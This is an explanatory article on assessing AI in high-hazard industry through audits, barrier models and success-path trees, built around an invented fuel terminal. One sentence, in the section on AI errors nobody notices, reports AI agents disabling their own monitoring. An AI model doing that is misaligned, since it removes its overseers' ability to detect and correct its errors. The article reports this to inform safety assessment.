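In an invented case, the pipeline to the fuel terminal has started to deliver petrol faster, and the supplier has retrained the forecasting tool. An auditor picks this update from the change log and traces it through the organisation.

| Requirement | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| The terminal approves each change before use. | Version 4 went live on 3 March. The manager signed the approval on 5 March. | Non-conformity |
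| Tests represent real conditions, including faults. | The test report covers 200 normal fillings, none of them with a stuck gauge. | Non-conformity |
| The terminal knows what data the supplier used. | The supplier describes the data by email but has not yet sent the records. | Improvement point |
| Operators understand the change. | Training records list all 12 operators, but two on the night shift don't know that the tool has changed. | Non-conformity |
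| Someone monitors accuracy and acts on it. | Errors passed the limit on 14 March. The responsible engineer restored version 3 that afternoon. | Requirement met |

By asking about the late signature, seemingly the most trivial of these findings, the auditor learns that the supplier can install updates remotely and that the manager heard about this update from an operator. The terminal has to stop the supplier from installing anything without its permission, because reminding the manager to sign sooner would not fix the problem.

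### What Havtil found in 2025

In Norway, many companies were still some way from passing such an audit. In Havtil's *Weak risk management of AI in high-hazard industry*, Lootz says the regulator found in its follow-up of the industry that many developers came from other fields and knew little about managing risk and barriers, risk assessment tools, or qualification requirements. Some did not understand how offshore work is done. The companies' safety experts could have made up for this, but Havtil saw cases where they had too little contact with the developers.

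Companies also often assessed risk one AI system at a time. Such assessments may be sound for each system but miss what happens when several run together among many people and teams. At the terminal, one tool might forecast filling times while another postpones valve inspections. The forecasting tool looks acceptable if the valve will work when the forecast is wrong, and postponing inspections looks acceptable if the forecast will be right when the valve fails, but neither assessment covers both failing at once. Havtil also found that many companies relied on a person to step in if the AI failed, without giving enough weight to research on how well people can do that.

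Competition made matters worse because companies worried about being left behind. These findings come from the conference paper *Risk Management and Uncertainty of Artificial Intelligence in a High Hazard Industry* (Lootz, Bergh and Heide, 2025), which argues that uncertainty should now carry more weight in safety decisions. When too little is known about a solution's effects, Norwegian rules already require a company to choose one that reduces the uncertainty.

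These are a regulator's observations, and Havtil did not publish how many companies had each problem. In its annual report for 2025, Havtil saw the industry maturing in its responsible use of AI. But in February 2026 Lootz still listed missing assessments of how digital technology affects safety, and AI systems that nobody had qualified.

By the time of the 2025 article, Havtil had received no reports of incidents involving AI, and nobody had investigated one. It had also seen no systematic reporting inside the companies, and there were no criteria for what to report, so the lack of reports could easily be misread as a lack of incidents. Lootz saw the missing reports as lost opportunities to learn.

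An incident is recorded as involving AI only if someone notices it, recognises that AI played a part, and thinks it worth reporting. If 20 incidents in a year involved AI and each had a 2 per cent chance of being recorded that way, the chance of receiving no such reports would be 0.98^20, or about two in three. Recognition is the weak point, because if a maintenance tool postpones an inspection and the valve later sticks, whoever writes the report will probably record a stuck valve and not mention the tool.

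Better records would need shared terms as well as criteria. At a workshop that Havtil held in October 2025 on using AI to learn from incidents, participants repeatedly raised the lack of a common classification of causes. Many companies were also reluctant to share details, for legal, competitive and security reasons. Even complete reporting would not give an accident rate unless companies also recorded how much they used the AI.

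### Safety analyses written with AI

AI can also become part of the management system itself. Engineers now use language models to draft hazard analyses, which list what could go wrong and what prevents it. Markussen and colleagues warned that human checks on AI-written documents and AI-assisted testing could become too weak. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) explains how this could happen even when everything the AI writes is correct.

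An engineer who starts with the AI's list of hazards tends to think of more of the same kinds. Checking the entries takes up most of the time because it is a bounded task, unlike searching for missing ones. If the engineer does think of something new, its absence from the list gives them a reason to doubt themselves. Managers who have seen a draft appear in minutes may also allow less time for the whole job.

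Siddique multiplies these effects together. Suppose an engineer working alone would find 85 per cent of the hazards and the AI finds 65 per cent. The AI's framing leaves the engineer with 80 per cent of the normal ability to find what it missed. The time spent on checking leaves 30 per cent of that, self-doubt 70 per cent of the remainder, and the shorter schedule 60 per cent of what is left. The product is about 0.10, so the engineer finds less than a tenth of the missing hazards and the total comes to 68 per cent. The same assumptions give different results for other ways of working:

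| Way of working | Hazards found |
|---|---|
| One engineer, no AI | 85% |
| AI drafts, engineer reviews | 68% |
| Three engineers and the AI work separately, then combine results | 88% |
| Engineer does the analysis, AI only formats and cross-references | 84% |
| Engineer finishes first, then AI looks for gaps | 90% |

Siddique chose these inputs for illustration, and nobody has measured them in real safety work. Some of the comparisons are also less striking than they look. The 88 per cent depends on having three engineers, and removing the AI from that formula lowers the result by less than 0.2 percentage points. Siddique says the "AI drafts" method matches the engineer when the AI's performance reaches 74 per cent, but the paper's own formula gives about 84 per cent, which would make the AI nearly as good as the engineer it was helping.

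Better models would change the ranking. If the AI found 90 per cent of hazards, the "AI drafts" method would find 91 per cent, more than the engineer working alone. But it is hard to tell when a model is that good. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, but no one has a complete list of a plant's hazards to check the AI against, and some hazards come to light only through accidents.

A thorough analysis and a lazy one can therefore look identical to an auditor on paper. Siddique suggests asking who worked first on each part of the analysis, what evidence shows that the AI was good enough for that role, and how many of the hazards came from the AI with only light editing. A dated list that the engineers wrote before they opened the AI tool would help considerably in answering these questions, but few companies will have one unless their procedure requires it.

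### The objection that audits reward paperwork

Critics say that audits measure how well a company documents safety, and that companies learn to produce the documents. Peter Bateman, editor of the magazine *Safeguard*, summarises research by Ben Hutchinson which found that health and safety audits were poor at picking up weak signals of disaster and served more as a source of comfort. A manager whose bonus depends on an audit score also has a reason to argue about the marking and little reason to show the auditor where things are going wrong.

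Even a correct audit finding may achieve nothing if no one acts on it. HSM's *Why safety audits fail* describes the Piper Alpha oil platform, where an explosion in 1988 led to 167 deaths. The fire pumps were set to manual, and staff could not reach the controls to start them. An audit had raised the problem five years earlier. HSM also describes audit reports with blank columns for who will act and by when.

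Auditors can fairly reply that the Piper Alpha audit found the hazard and that managers failed in how they responded. On this view, the remedy is a stricter audit, in which auditors track old findings until they are fixed and check documents against the work itself. The Vår Energi case partly supports them. More than a hundred documents did not satisfy the auditors there, because the specific thing they were looking for was missing.

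The Equinor case supports this view less well. Havtil's *Order to Equinor* (2025) follows from a 2022 audit, after which the regulator told the company to draw up criteria for Novos, the automated drilling technology that Vår Energi also used. Five of Equinor's facilities had it at the time. Havtil held three meetings with the company in 2023 and asked several times for clearer criteria. It then learned through other work that Novos was in use, or soon would be, on several more rigs. In September 2025 Equinor confirmed this and said it still rated the technology "ready for first use", with the qualification unchanged since the original audit. Havtil called this a serious breach. In December it ordered Equinor to complete the demonstration before using Novos on any further facilities, with a deadline of 1 June 2026.

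The auditors identified the right problem in 2022, but the technology kept spreading for more than three years. A regulator can issue a second order, but an internal auditor who reports to the managers responsible for the delay has fewer options. Those managers may find it cheaper to improve the procedure on paper than to hold up a rig.

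## The view that safety rests on independent barriers

Other assessors assume that managers will sometimes put off a repair, operators will get tired and software will sometimes be wrong. They want to know what stops the petrol when that happens. At the fuel terminal, they would ask to see the high-level switch close the inlet valve in a test, then ask what else could stop the flow if that valve jammed.

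This thinking underlies Norway's offshore rules. In Havtil's *AI on the fast track*, a summary of the DNV survey, the regulator accepts that errors and accidents may occur however hard engineers try to make a system safe, and expects barriers to take over when they do.

Two ordinary barriers can also protect better than one excellent barrier, and they are much easier to test. Suppose the switch fails once in every 100 times the terminal needs it, and a separate shutdown at the pumping station also fails once in 100. If nothing can disable both, they fail together once in 10,000 times. About 300 tests without a failure can show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a device fails less than once in 100 times. Showing that a single device fails less than once in 10,000 times would take about 30,000 tests, which is more than any terminal will run on a valve.

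The calculation holds only if nothing can disable both barriers. Hauge and Øien (2016), in *Guidance for barrier management in the petroleum industry*, written for the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, quote Norway's requirement for "sufficient independence" between barriers. Under the regulator's guidelines, this means a single fault should not be able to impair several important barriers at once. Joseph (2021), in *Use of Live Barrier Models to Manage Risk*, applies a similar test at a gas liquefaction company in Trinidad, where a valid barrier must be effective, independent and auditable.

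### What a barrier is made of

A barrier function is the job a barrier has to do, such as stopping the flow before a tank overflows. Hauge and Øien break each function down into smaller ones until every branch ends in named equipment or people. Their main example is preventing oil and gas leaks from process equipment, which they divide into preventing leaks from process upsets, from corrosion and wear, during normal operation and during maintenance. One branch ends with an operator shutting down production by hand. For that to work, the platform needs a procedure for responding to the alarm, an operator in the control room, a push-button and valves that close.

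Norway's regulator recognises three kinds of barrier element. Technical elements are equipment and systems, operational elements are the actions people must take, and organisational elements are people with defined roles and the right competence. Not all companies follow this scheme. Equinor, for example, defines only technical and operational elements. Hauge and Øien consider the choice of labels less important than everyone on a project using the same ones.

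It matters which safety measures a company counts as barriers. Training, audits and good planning all reduce the chance of an accident. If a company counts them all as barriers, its list will be long and reassuring, but few of the items could stop a leak. Hauge and Øien propose a stricter definition, under which barriers are planned measures for situations where staff have already lost control. By that definition, the terminal's AI forecasting tool is an ordinary control measure rather than a barrier against an overflow, because it helps staff keep a normal delivery on schedule.

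Engineers use the term **performance-influencing factors** for the conditions that make a barrier work better or worse, such as maintenance, weather, workload, training and safety culture. Culture and management therefore have only a supporting role in this view. A good culture makes it more likely that the operator will press the button in time, but it can't help if the button doesn't close the valve. The list of possible factors is very long, so Hauge and Øien advise picking a manageable number that can serve as indirect measures of a barrier's condition.

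### A bow-tie for the fuel terminal

To draw a bow-tie for the terminal, an assessor would write "petrol overflows from the tank" in the middle of a page. The assessor would then write the causes on the left, each with a line to the middle. The pipeline might deliver faster than planned, the operator might send petrol to a nearly full tank, or the gauge might stick.

The assessor then places barriers on each line. The high-level alarm, together with the operator who responds to it, can prevent an overflow from a fast delivery or a wrong choice of tank. The alarm depends on the gauge, so when the gauge sticks, the only barrier left is the high-level switch, which works independently of the gauge and therefore goes on all three lines.

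The right-hand side shows what could follow an overflow, such as a fire, an explosion or petrol running into a river. The wall around the tank keeps the petrol out of the river and limits the size of a fire. Gas detectors can warn people to leave, and a ban on vehicles and welding near the tank makes ignition less likely.

Joseph adds smaller branches for conditions that weaken a barrier. For example, corrosion might make the inlet valve stick, and regular testing would reveal it. Joseph also treats thin protection on the left side as a warning sign, because the plant would then depend on limiting damage from accidents it could have prevented.

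Bow-tie diagrams can make barriers look more separate than they are. The alarm and the switch, for example, have separate boxes but share the inlet valve. *Barrier Management in the Design of Unattended Offshore Oil and Gas Installations* (Bunn, 2017) lists many such links on platforms without a permanent crew. One fire and gas detection system may start both the emergency shutdown and the firefighting equipment. A diagram would show these as two barriers, but a fault in the detection system could keep both from starting automatically. An assessor can find such links by listing the equipment, power supply, software and people that each barrier depends on and looking for repeats.

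### Equinor's three roles for AI

Safety staff at Equinor found the usual ways of assessing AI of little help with major accidents. In *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk*, Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025) object that some methods test a model's predictions in laboratory-like conditions and ignore the plant around it, while others are so comprehensive that companies struggle to apply them. The European Union's AI Act ranks systems by the threat they pose to human and social values, a different concept of risk from the one engineers use for explosions.

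They propose including AI in the company's existing barrier model, where it can act as a barrier element, affect the condition of technical elements, or affect how well people carry out safety-critical tasks. The table applies these roles to the fuel terminal.

| Role of the AI | Example at the terminal | What could happen if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Acts as a barrier element | Camera software recognises an overflow and closes the valve | The valve stays open unless another barrier closes it |
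| Affects technical elements | Software judges the valve's condition and proposes when to test it | The valve stays broken for longer before anyone finds out |
| Affects human tasks | Software diagnoses the cause when dozens of alarms sound at once | The operator takes the wrong action, or acts too late |

AI that only judges the condition of equipment is harder to recognise as a safety matter than AI that closes a valve, which is already subject to strict standards. A single model may monitor every safety valve on a site, and if it misreads the signs of wear, it can weaken all of those barriers together. An assessor should therefore record how many barriers each AI tool affects, as well as how it affects each one.

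Ringstad and colleagues point out that a company using AI to support operators has to choose whether to test the AI alone, the operator alone, or the two together. Only the combined test would show whether an accurate tool leads operators to stop looking at the gauge. They also criticise other approaches for relying too heavily on people as the last line of defence.

The paper does not include a trial of the approach, which its authors say still needs practical tools. They think AI that changes after approval is perhaps the most important difficulty, and they want qualification to continue throughout a system's life. Havtil's 2025 order to Equinor, where the authors work, showed that the company has struggled to do this.

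### When the AI is wrong and nobody notices

DNV has drawn a bow-tie diagram for AI itself. Markussen and colleagues place at its center an AI system that has delivered data or a command that makes the operation unsafe. The causes on the left include poor training, bad data, model drift, software bugs, hardware failures and hacking. To prevent these from doing harm, a company can check incoming data, compare the AI's outputs with those of a tool that works differently, or have the AI output an estimate of its uncertainty. The barriers on the right are an operator's override, a separate control function that can take over, a safety function that shuts the process down, and restrictions such as keeping people out of the area.

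An operator can override the AI or manually start a backup only after noticing that something is wrong. The AI may not raise an alarm, because a model in a situation missing from its training data can produce an answer that looks normal. Markussen and colleagues expect detecting such problems to be the main challenge in many uses of AI, especially where a company relies on people to notice them.

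They also don't count an override as independent if it runs as software on the same hardware as the AI. Suppose the terminal let an AI operate the inlet valve and put a "take over" button on the same computer. If the computer froze with the valve open, the button would stop working too. A hard-wired switch that cuts power to the valve would avoid this problem if the valve were designed to close when it loses power, though someone would still have to know when to use the switch.

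Automatic detection works best where a few measurements are enough to define what is safe. The high-level switch, for example, works whether a bad forecast, a bug or a hacker caused the high level. Markussen and colleagues think that in such cases a company may be able to argue that AI in the control system doesn't reduce safety. They add that developers should train the AI to stay well away from the limits, or it will cause needless shutdowns.

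Some operations become unsafe if everything stops. A drilling rig that holds its position with thrusters would drift if someone switched them all off, so it needs an independent control function that can take over. Often a person has to decide when to use it, and that person needs enough time and a deep understanding of the process. Markussen and colleagues consider this understanding far more valuable in most cases than knowing how the AI works. Even an expert can miss a small deviation, or may be reading measurements that have passed through the same faulty software. Research on how well people monitor automation gives further reason to doubt that a person will reliably step in when needed.

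Makers of aircraft, trains and cars often have to build the control function itself to a very high standard. This is by far the most demanding strategy, and Markussen and colleagues note that few people in Norway have experience with it. More testing is not an easy alternative, because software can receive too many combinations of inputs to test them all. Years of operation without trouble don't rule out a dangerous combination that has yet to occur.

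Some AI can also weaken the checks on itself. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two such incidents, which OpenAI disclosed in October 2026. Both were software incidents, and neither involved an industrial plant.

### Worked example 1: two checks with a shared weakness

Suppose the terminal relies on its AI tool and on an operator's own check to spot a developing overflow, and each misses 10 per cent of events. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same event in 1 per cent of cases (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01).

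Now suppose that a fifth of each barrier's misses come from a shared cause, such as the gauge that both read. The shared cause makes both miss in 2 per cent of cases (0.2 × 0.1). Each also misses 8 per cent for its own reasons, and these misses coincide in 0.64 per cent of cases (0.08²). The pair would therefore miss about 2.6 per cent of developing overflows, or 26 in 1,000, instead of the 10 they would miss if their misses were independent.

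| Each check misses | Share of misses with a common cause | Calculation | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 0.1² | 1.0% |
| 10% | A fifth | 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.08² | 2.6% |
| 10% | Half | 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.05² | 5.3% |
| 5% | A fifth | 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.04² | 1.2% |

With these figures, making both the AI and the operator twice as reliable reduces joint misses to 1.2 per cent. Removing the shared cause without improving either reduces them to 1 per cent. A second gauge for the operator may therefore prevent more misses than a much better AI model.

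Engineers call the fraction of failures with a shared cause the beta factor, and for a long time the oil industry estimated it mostly from expert judgement and nuclear data. For *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six installations and discussed the failures with staff. They proposed general values of 12 per cent for shutdown valves and 20 per cent for fire dampers, which close ventilation ducts, where a standard handbook had used 5 per cent for both. The new value was higher for every main group of equipment they studied, so earlier calculations had probably overestimated the protection that backups provide.

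The exact values are less certain than that conclusion. The value for fire dampers is based on only 44 dangerous hidden failures, and some installations had no shared failures in certain groups. *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021) has since updated the handbook's values with more operating experience. All these data concern equipment, so they cannot show how many of an AI's misses an operator would share. An operator who looks only at the AI's screen could share far more than a fifth of them.

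Safety standards already limit how much risk reduction a company can claim from human action. According to Markussen and colleagues, the standards recommend assuming that a barrier a person has to activate fails at least one time in ten. For control software developed outside the strict safety standards, a company must also assume a dangerous hidden fault more than once every ten years. If an operator is the only barrier, the company can therefore claim at best about one uncaught fault per century. A company with 20 such systems would have to expect one every five years, which is too many if each could kill several people.

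### Worked example 2: testing a valve less often

A barrier can fail without anyone noticing. A shutdown valve may stand open for months, and if it sticks, staff may find out only in a test or an emergency. Regular tests limit how long such a fault can stay hidden.

Suppose a valve is equally likely to fail at any time, and that every test finds the fault and leads to a quick repair. On average, a fault then appears halfway between two tests and stays hidden for half the interval. The average probability of failure on demand, meaning the chance that the valve doesn't work when needed, is therefore roughly:

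failure rate × test interval ÷ 2

A hypothetical valve develops hidden faults at a rate of 0.008 a year. With yearly tests, its average probability of failure is 0.008 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.004. An AI tool then reports that the valve looks healthy and recommends testing it every two years, which would double the probability to 0.008 × 2 ÷ 2 = 0.008. Hauge and Øien give less than 0.005 as an example of a requirement for a single blowdown valve, which releases pressure in an emergency. A blowdown valve with these figures would meet the requirement if tested yearly but miss it if tested every two years, even though its fault rate is the same.

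Markussen and colleagues warn that companies could use AI analysis to argue for longer test intervals in this way. The argument can be sound if the AI finds faults between tests. To make up for doubling the interval, it would have to reveal half of the hidden faults as soon as they appear, which would halve the rate of those left for the test to find. An assessor should ask for evidence that the AI can find these hidden faults. A good record of predicting worn pump bearings would not be enough, because some valve faults may show only when the valve has to move.

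Fewer tests can also have a safety benefit. Bunn points out that people have to visit an unattended platform to inspect, test and maintain its equipment, and that every visit exposes them to the platform's hazards. The company has to weigh that risk against the risk from a valve that stays broken for longer.

### Keeping track of barriers between tests

Norwegian rules require staff to know which barriers are out of action or impaired, and many installations use a display for this. Hauge and Øien describe a panel on the Goliat production vessel that marks every piece of safety-critical equipment green, yellow or red. It draws on fault alarms, overdue tests, open repair orders and records of functions that staff have blocked. Users can start from a whole area and work down to a single device.

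The colours depend on rules that someone has to choose. Under the rules Joseph describes, a barrier that is overdue for inspection counts as partially effective if there is adequate backup, and a temporary repair that has passed its approved end date generally counts as impaired. A plant can also decide in advance when to shut down equipment, for example if fewer than two effective groups of barriers remain against a given threat.

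A green light means that nobody has recorded a fault, but the valve might still fail to close. If maintenance staff record a fault badly, the panel will be wrong. Hauge and Øien warn that users soon stop trusting a panel when nobody acts on their complaints about it. The Goliat panel at first covered only equipment, and Joseph's model leaves out human barriers. Such a display could be entirely green while the only person trained to launch the lifeboat is off sick.

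To pick up slower changes, Equinor, then called Statoil, had experts review the condition of its technical barriers every month or two. Some companies also inspect them thoroughly every five years. AI could help with all of these checks by finding patterns in the records. But if the same AI recommends postponing a valve's test and also supplies the green light on the panel, the panel is no longer an independent check on that valve.

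### Limits of barrier models

A bow-tie protects only against events that someone has thought of. If nobody at the terminal realises that two AI tools can make each other's mistakes worse, that cause will have no line on the diagram and no barrier against it.

The probabilities can also be less complete than they look, because engineers normally leave out software errors when they calculate how often a safety function fails. This follows the standards' assumption that very strict development makes such errors negligible compared with hardware faults, a simplification that Markussen and colleagues concede is open to criticism. The assumption doesn't apply to AI developed outside those standards, and there is no agreed way to calculate a figure to replace it.

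An organisation can also be a common cause of barrier failures. An investigation cited by Hauge and Øien attributed the Deepwater Horizon accident of 2010, which killed 11 people, to a series of decisions, misjudgements and omissions rather than one technical failure. Calculations of shared failures traditionally cover only technical systems. At the terminal, the switch, the gas detectors and the wall may have no parts in common, but one manager who cuts the maintenance budget can weaken all three. Assessors who rely on barriers therefore still need interviews and audits to find out who makes such decisions and why.

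Having the right model doesn't mean a company will maintain its barriers. Norway's rules have long centred on barriers, but *How to reduce the risk of errors when handling maritime incidents*, from the regulator Havtil, reports that recent audits have repeatedly found breaches involving stability, ballast and positioning systems, along with weaknesses in the industry's barrier management.

Bow-ties also give little information about how much has to work at the same time. The terminal's diagram shows an alarm, an operator and a valve, but an alarm that sounds two minutes before the overflow is no use if the valve takes three minutes to close. Success paths specify which combinations are sufficient, and under what conditions.

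## The view that assessment should start from what must go right

At the fuel terminal, some assessors would start with the desired outcome, that the petrol stays in the tank, and ask what has to work to achieve it. A person or an instrument has to detect the rising level, a signal has to reach the inlet valve, and the valve has to close before the petrol reaches the top. An inspector can then check each of these requirements.

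Argonne National Laboratory, a US government laboratory that has worked on reactor safety since 1946, turned this approach into a method for the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, which regulates US offshore oil and gas. In *Risk-Based Evaluation of Offshore Oil and Gas Operations*, Hamilton (2018) explains why Argonne did not simply copy the nuclear industry's risk calculations. A nuclear plant stays in one place and runs steadily for most of its life, while offshore crews drill, repair and close wells in changing depths, pressures and weather. Sensors are also hard to use deep in a well. Argonne therefore wanted a method that could start without precise failure statistics.

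The idea is older than Argonne's version. In *A Framework for Identification of Lessons Learned from Offshore Operational Data*, Nelson traces it to work at a US nuclear test reactor in 1978 and to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Nelson worked on a closely related method at DNV, then called DNV GL.

Argonne counts only physical things as barriers. People, training and procedures belong in a barrier's success paths because they affect whether it works. At the terminal, the barrier would be the inlet valve, which would go at the top of the success-path diagram. One path to closing it would include the alarm and the operator, and another would include the high-level switch. The AI forecasting tool would not count as a barrier here either, however accurate it was.

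### A success tree for a drilling valve

The method begins by naming a barrier and its job. One of Argonne's examples is a safety valve that drilling crews keep on the rig floor. If fluid starts to flow up through the drill pipe, the crew screws the valve onto the top of the pipe and closes it. The valve can weigh several hundred pounds.

The analyst then lists every piece of equipment, software and human action the barrier needs, and joins them with gates. An AND gate means that everything below it must work, while an OR gate means that any one branch is enough. The result is a success tree. In words, the tree for this valve is:

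- **Fluid stays inside the drill pipe** if both of these are true:
  - The valve is rated for the highest pressure expected at the surface.
  - The crew can install and operate it, which requires **all** of the following:
    - The valve is on the rig floor, in working order and open.
    - Its threads match the pipe.
    - The special wrench for closing it is there.
    - The top of the pipe is at working height.
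    - A lifting device is available, if the crew needs one.
    - Trained people are available.
    - The crew tests the valve periodically.

The valve has to be open at first because screwing a closed valve onto a flowing pipe would be very hard, like capping a running garden hose. Argonne's template also has space for alternatives, support systems and outside threats. The last-resort alternative is to cut the pipe if the crew cannot install or close the valve. Support systems include power for an electric hoist, and one outside threat is hot fluid spraying from the pipe, which could keep the crew away.

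Hamilton describes two accidents in the Gulf of Mexico in which a crew had the valve but could not use it. In September 2012, a well began to flow while a crew was pulling tubing out of it, and fluid shot 30 to 40 feet into the air. The crew needed the hoist to lift the valve, but the hoist was lowering other tubing. Argonne suggests fitting handles so workers could lift such a valve themselves, which would add a second branch under an OR gate. In an earlier accident, sand and cement from a previous job had blocked the valve. The blowout caused a significant spill and contributed to the death of a crew member.

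A list of barriers could have included a valve on both rigs. The tree is more useful because it covers the hoist and the valve's condition. However, Argonne published the tree after both accidents, so its match with the causes is weak evidence that an analyst would have thought of the hoist beforehand.

### When paths share parts

Argonne also drew success trees for the blind shear ram of a blowout preventer, a stack of large valves that can seal a well in an emergency. The ram is the only part of the stack that can both cut the drill pipe and seal the well. A crew can close it by pressing a button. It can also close as part of an emergency disconnection of the rig, or automatically if the preventer loses contact with the rig. A remotely operated underwater vehicle can close it too, as can an acoustic signal on some designs.

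Hamilton gives failure probabilities for the first three routes. The button fails about once in 81 attempts, the emergency disconnection once in 63 and the automatic system once in 69. If the routes failed independently, all three would fail together about once in 350,000 attempts (81 × 63 × 69). Argonne estimates that the combined system fails once in 179 attempts.

The difference is so large because the routes share many parts, including the ram's hydraulic seals. Adding a fourth way to send the signal would do little about a leaking seal. The tree also showed a possible shared software failure, since the rig's duplicate control computers run the same program.

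Argonne's figure of once in 179 covers only whether the ram would receive the pressure to close, not whether it would then cut the pipe and seal the well, so it is not the chance that the well stays open. Data on many components were sparse or missing, and experts had to estimate some of the inputs. The finding that the shared parts have a very large effect is therefore more trustworthy than the exact number.

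### Live data and decision rules

DNV GL's method adds live information on what is available now to a tree drawn during design, which shows only what should be available. The method connects a bow-tie diagram to a "response tree", which shows all the success paths for one barrier and changes as equipment fails.

In Nelson's example, the blowout preventer has two control units on the seabed. One unit fails, as does a line connecting the two. The display uses red for paths that need the failed equipment and green for those that still work. It then highlights the preferred path, using criteria that engineers set in advance, and the crew or the control system can switch to it. The equipment panel on the Goliat vessel shows which devices have faults, but a response tree also shows whether the remaining devices are enough to do the job.

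The last step is to decide what staff must do when an element fails or deteriorates. DNV GL's example for a blowout preventer sets minimum requirements for drilling to continue, including two working sets of cutting rams, at least one of which can seal the well. If the preventer no longer meets the requirements, the crew must stop drilling and bring it to the surface for repair. A company can agree such rules with the regulator before anyone is under pressure to keep the rig working.

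Diagrams of failure can also be used for live monitoring. *Qualitative fault tree analysis of blowout preventer control system* (2017) applies them to real-time monitoring of the same kind of equipment.

The best evidence that showing success paths helps operators comes from the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Norway. Researchers there built a prototype display that continuously assessed a plant's critical safety functions and the success paths for maintaining them. In *The experimental evaluation of the success path monitoring system*, Marshall, Baker and colleagues (1988) observed 16 reactor operators dealing with complex disturbances on a simulator and found that they were faster and more accurate with the display than without it.

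The researchers compared performance, which is better evidence than asking operators whether they like a display. But 16 is a small number, and the summary of the trial doesn't give the size of either improvement. The display also assessed known functions and paths in a simulated plant. Newer experiments with AI advice are a better guide to whether that advice helps.

### The well-plugging study

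In 2016, Argonne and DNV GL tested the combined method with people from 15 organisations, including oil companies, drilling contractors, service companies and regulators. Ahluwalia, Braun and Gevondyan (2017), in *Decision Support for Dynamic Barrier Management*, describe two workshops, each lasting two days, with 27 specialists. Their task was to close a hypothetical well in the Gulf of Mexico with three cement plugs. They had time to work through only the lowest plug.

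The group drew separate trees for designing, installing and testing the plug. The organisers asked for conditions that had to be true, because people easily slip into writing a procedure. Someone can verify a condition such as "the top of the cement is at the planned depth", whereas a crew can complete a step such as "pump the cement" badly. The specialists also marked "showstoppers", conditions that would put the whole plug at risk if the crew could not meet them.

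They then agreed what would count as success for each condition and what to do if a condition was not met. The table simplifies three entries from the installation tree.

| Condition | Evidence of success | Alternative if the crew can't achieve it |
|---|---|---|
| The tubing can withstand the pumping pressure | It passes a pressure test | Pull the tubing out, or place the cement through a separate coiled tube |
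| The well accepts cement at a suitable rate | Rate and pressure match the design | If nothing flows, use a coiled tube; if flow is low, change the cement or pump acid; if flow is high, use more cement or change it |
| The pipe surface is clean enough for a seal | Samples guide the choice of cleaning fluid, and a final pressure test confirms the seal | Brush and flush the tubing, use a chemical cleaner or send down a camera |

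Participants thought the main benefit was having these alternatives ready. A rig working in very deep water can cost more than $1 million a day, and crews often lose time deciding what to do after a surprise. Participants also said it was "a miracle" that such a mixed group had agreed on the trees, though the idea had taken them some time to grasp.

These are opinions from people who had just spent four days on the exercise. Nobody compared their trees with the work of a similar group using another method, or measured time saved on a real well. The group also left blank the columns for where live information would come from and who would make each decision. The proposed traffic-light dashboard remained a concept, and the group had no time to agree on a tree for regulatory compliance. A cement plug has no moving parts, so the exercise did little to test how people would switch between paths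 during an emergency. The study therefore supports the method for joint planning by specialists, but gives little evidence about its use in live operations.

### Does it take less work than listing failures?

Argonne argues that success is easier to define than failure. A valve can fail in many ways, and a contractor and a regulator may disagree about which ones matter, but both want the valve to hold pressure. Hamilton calls the method the fastest systematic way to find the root causes of operational safety risks. Ahluwalia and colleagues also consider it an advantage that a system can succeed in fewer ways than it can fail.

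HPI's *Dependable Systems Course* (2013), from a German university institute, teaches the opposite. It says that people often find it easier to agree on what counts as failure than on what counts as success, and that in practice there are more ways to succeed than to fail. People can also confuse success with efficiency. At the terminal, for example, a "successful delivery" might mean one that finishes on time. Argonne avoids this problem by defining success narrowly, as a barrier performing its safety function.

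Whether the list of ways to succeed or the list of ways to fail is shorter depends on how the system is built. Suppose there are five separate ways to close a valve, each of which needs six parts of its own. Any one of these five sets of parts is enough for success. To stop all five ways, one part must fail in each, and there are 6⁵ = 7,776 ways to choose those parts. Now suppose a signal must pass through ten stages, each with a main device and a spare. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 routes for the signal, but only ten pairs of devices whose joint failure would block it.

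A tree can represent all these combinations with far fewer boxes than writing them out would take. The tree can show either success or failure. If stopping the flow requires an alarm **and** an operator **and** a valve, the flow won't be stopped if the alarm **or** the operator **or** the valve fails. An analyst can turn a success tree into a fault tree by replacing each box with its opposite and swapping the AND and OR gates. Both trees then have the same number of boxes and give the same probabilities.

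Any saving must therefore come from how much detail the analyst includes. The US nuclear regulator's *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) explains that a system's boundary determines how comprehensive an analysis is, and that the smallest parts the analyst considers determine how detailed it is. A success tree may have one box for "the valve closes" where a fault tree lists a stuck valve, a broken spring and a loss of hydraulic pressure, but the analyst could also have ended the fault tree at "the valve does not close".

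Stopping early makes sense if an inspector only needs to know whether the valve closes, but it helps less when an engineer has to choose between a new spring and a new pump. Argonne met this limit while working on standards for coiled tubing, a long continuous pipe that crews feed into wells. Its success trees included a box requiring all relevant components to work as expected. An industry group then had to analyse how those components could fail, and found too little data to rank the failures by frequency.

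Argonne's approach still includes attention to failure. Chen, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *Success Path Method as a Recommended Practice for Enhanced Quality*, propose the method for organisations that do risky work with very few accidents, and the first trait they list for these organisations is a preoccupation with failure. The threats section of Argonne's template is also a short list of things that could go wrong.

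Assessors still need to look for failures because a success tree can omit a requirement. If the drilling valve's tree had no box for the hoist, every box could be green while the hoist was in use elsewhere. A fault tree can have the same gap, but someone who asks "what could stop us lifting this valve?" may think of the hoist. It would be sensible to draw the success tree first and then have someone who did not draw it look for ways each path could fail.

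### Adding an AI tool to the tree

Argonne's published examples cover equipment and operations such as valves, cement plugs, cranes and drilling. None includes an AI model in a success path. Hamilton mentions that AI could later help predict when a barrier will weaken. That use would put AI in the monitoring system, where its errors would also need checking.

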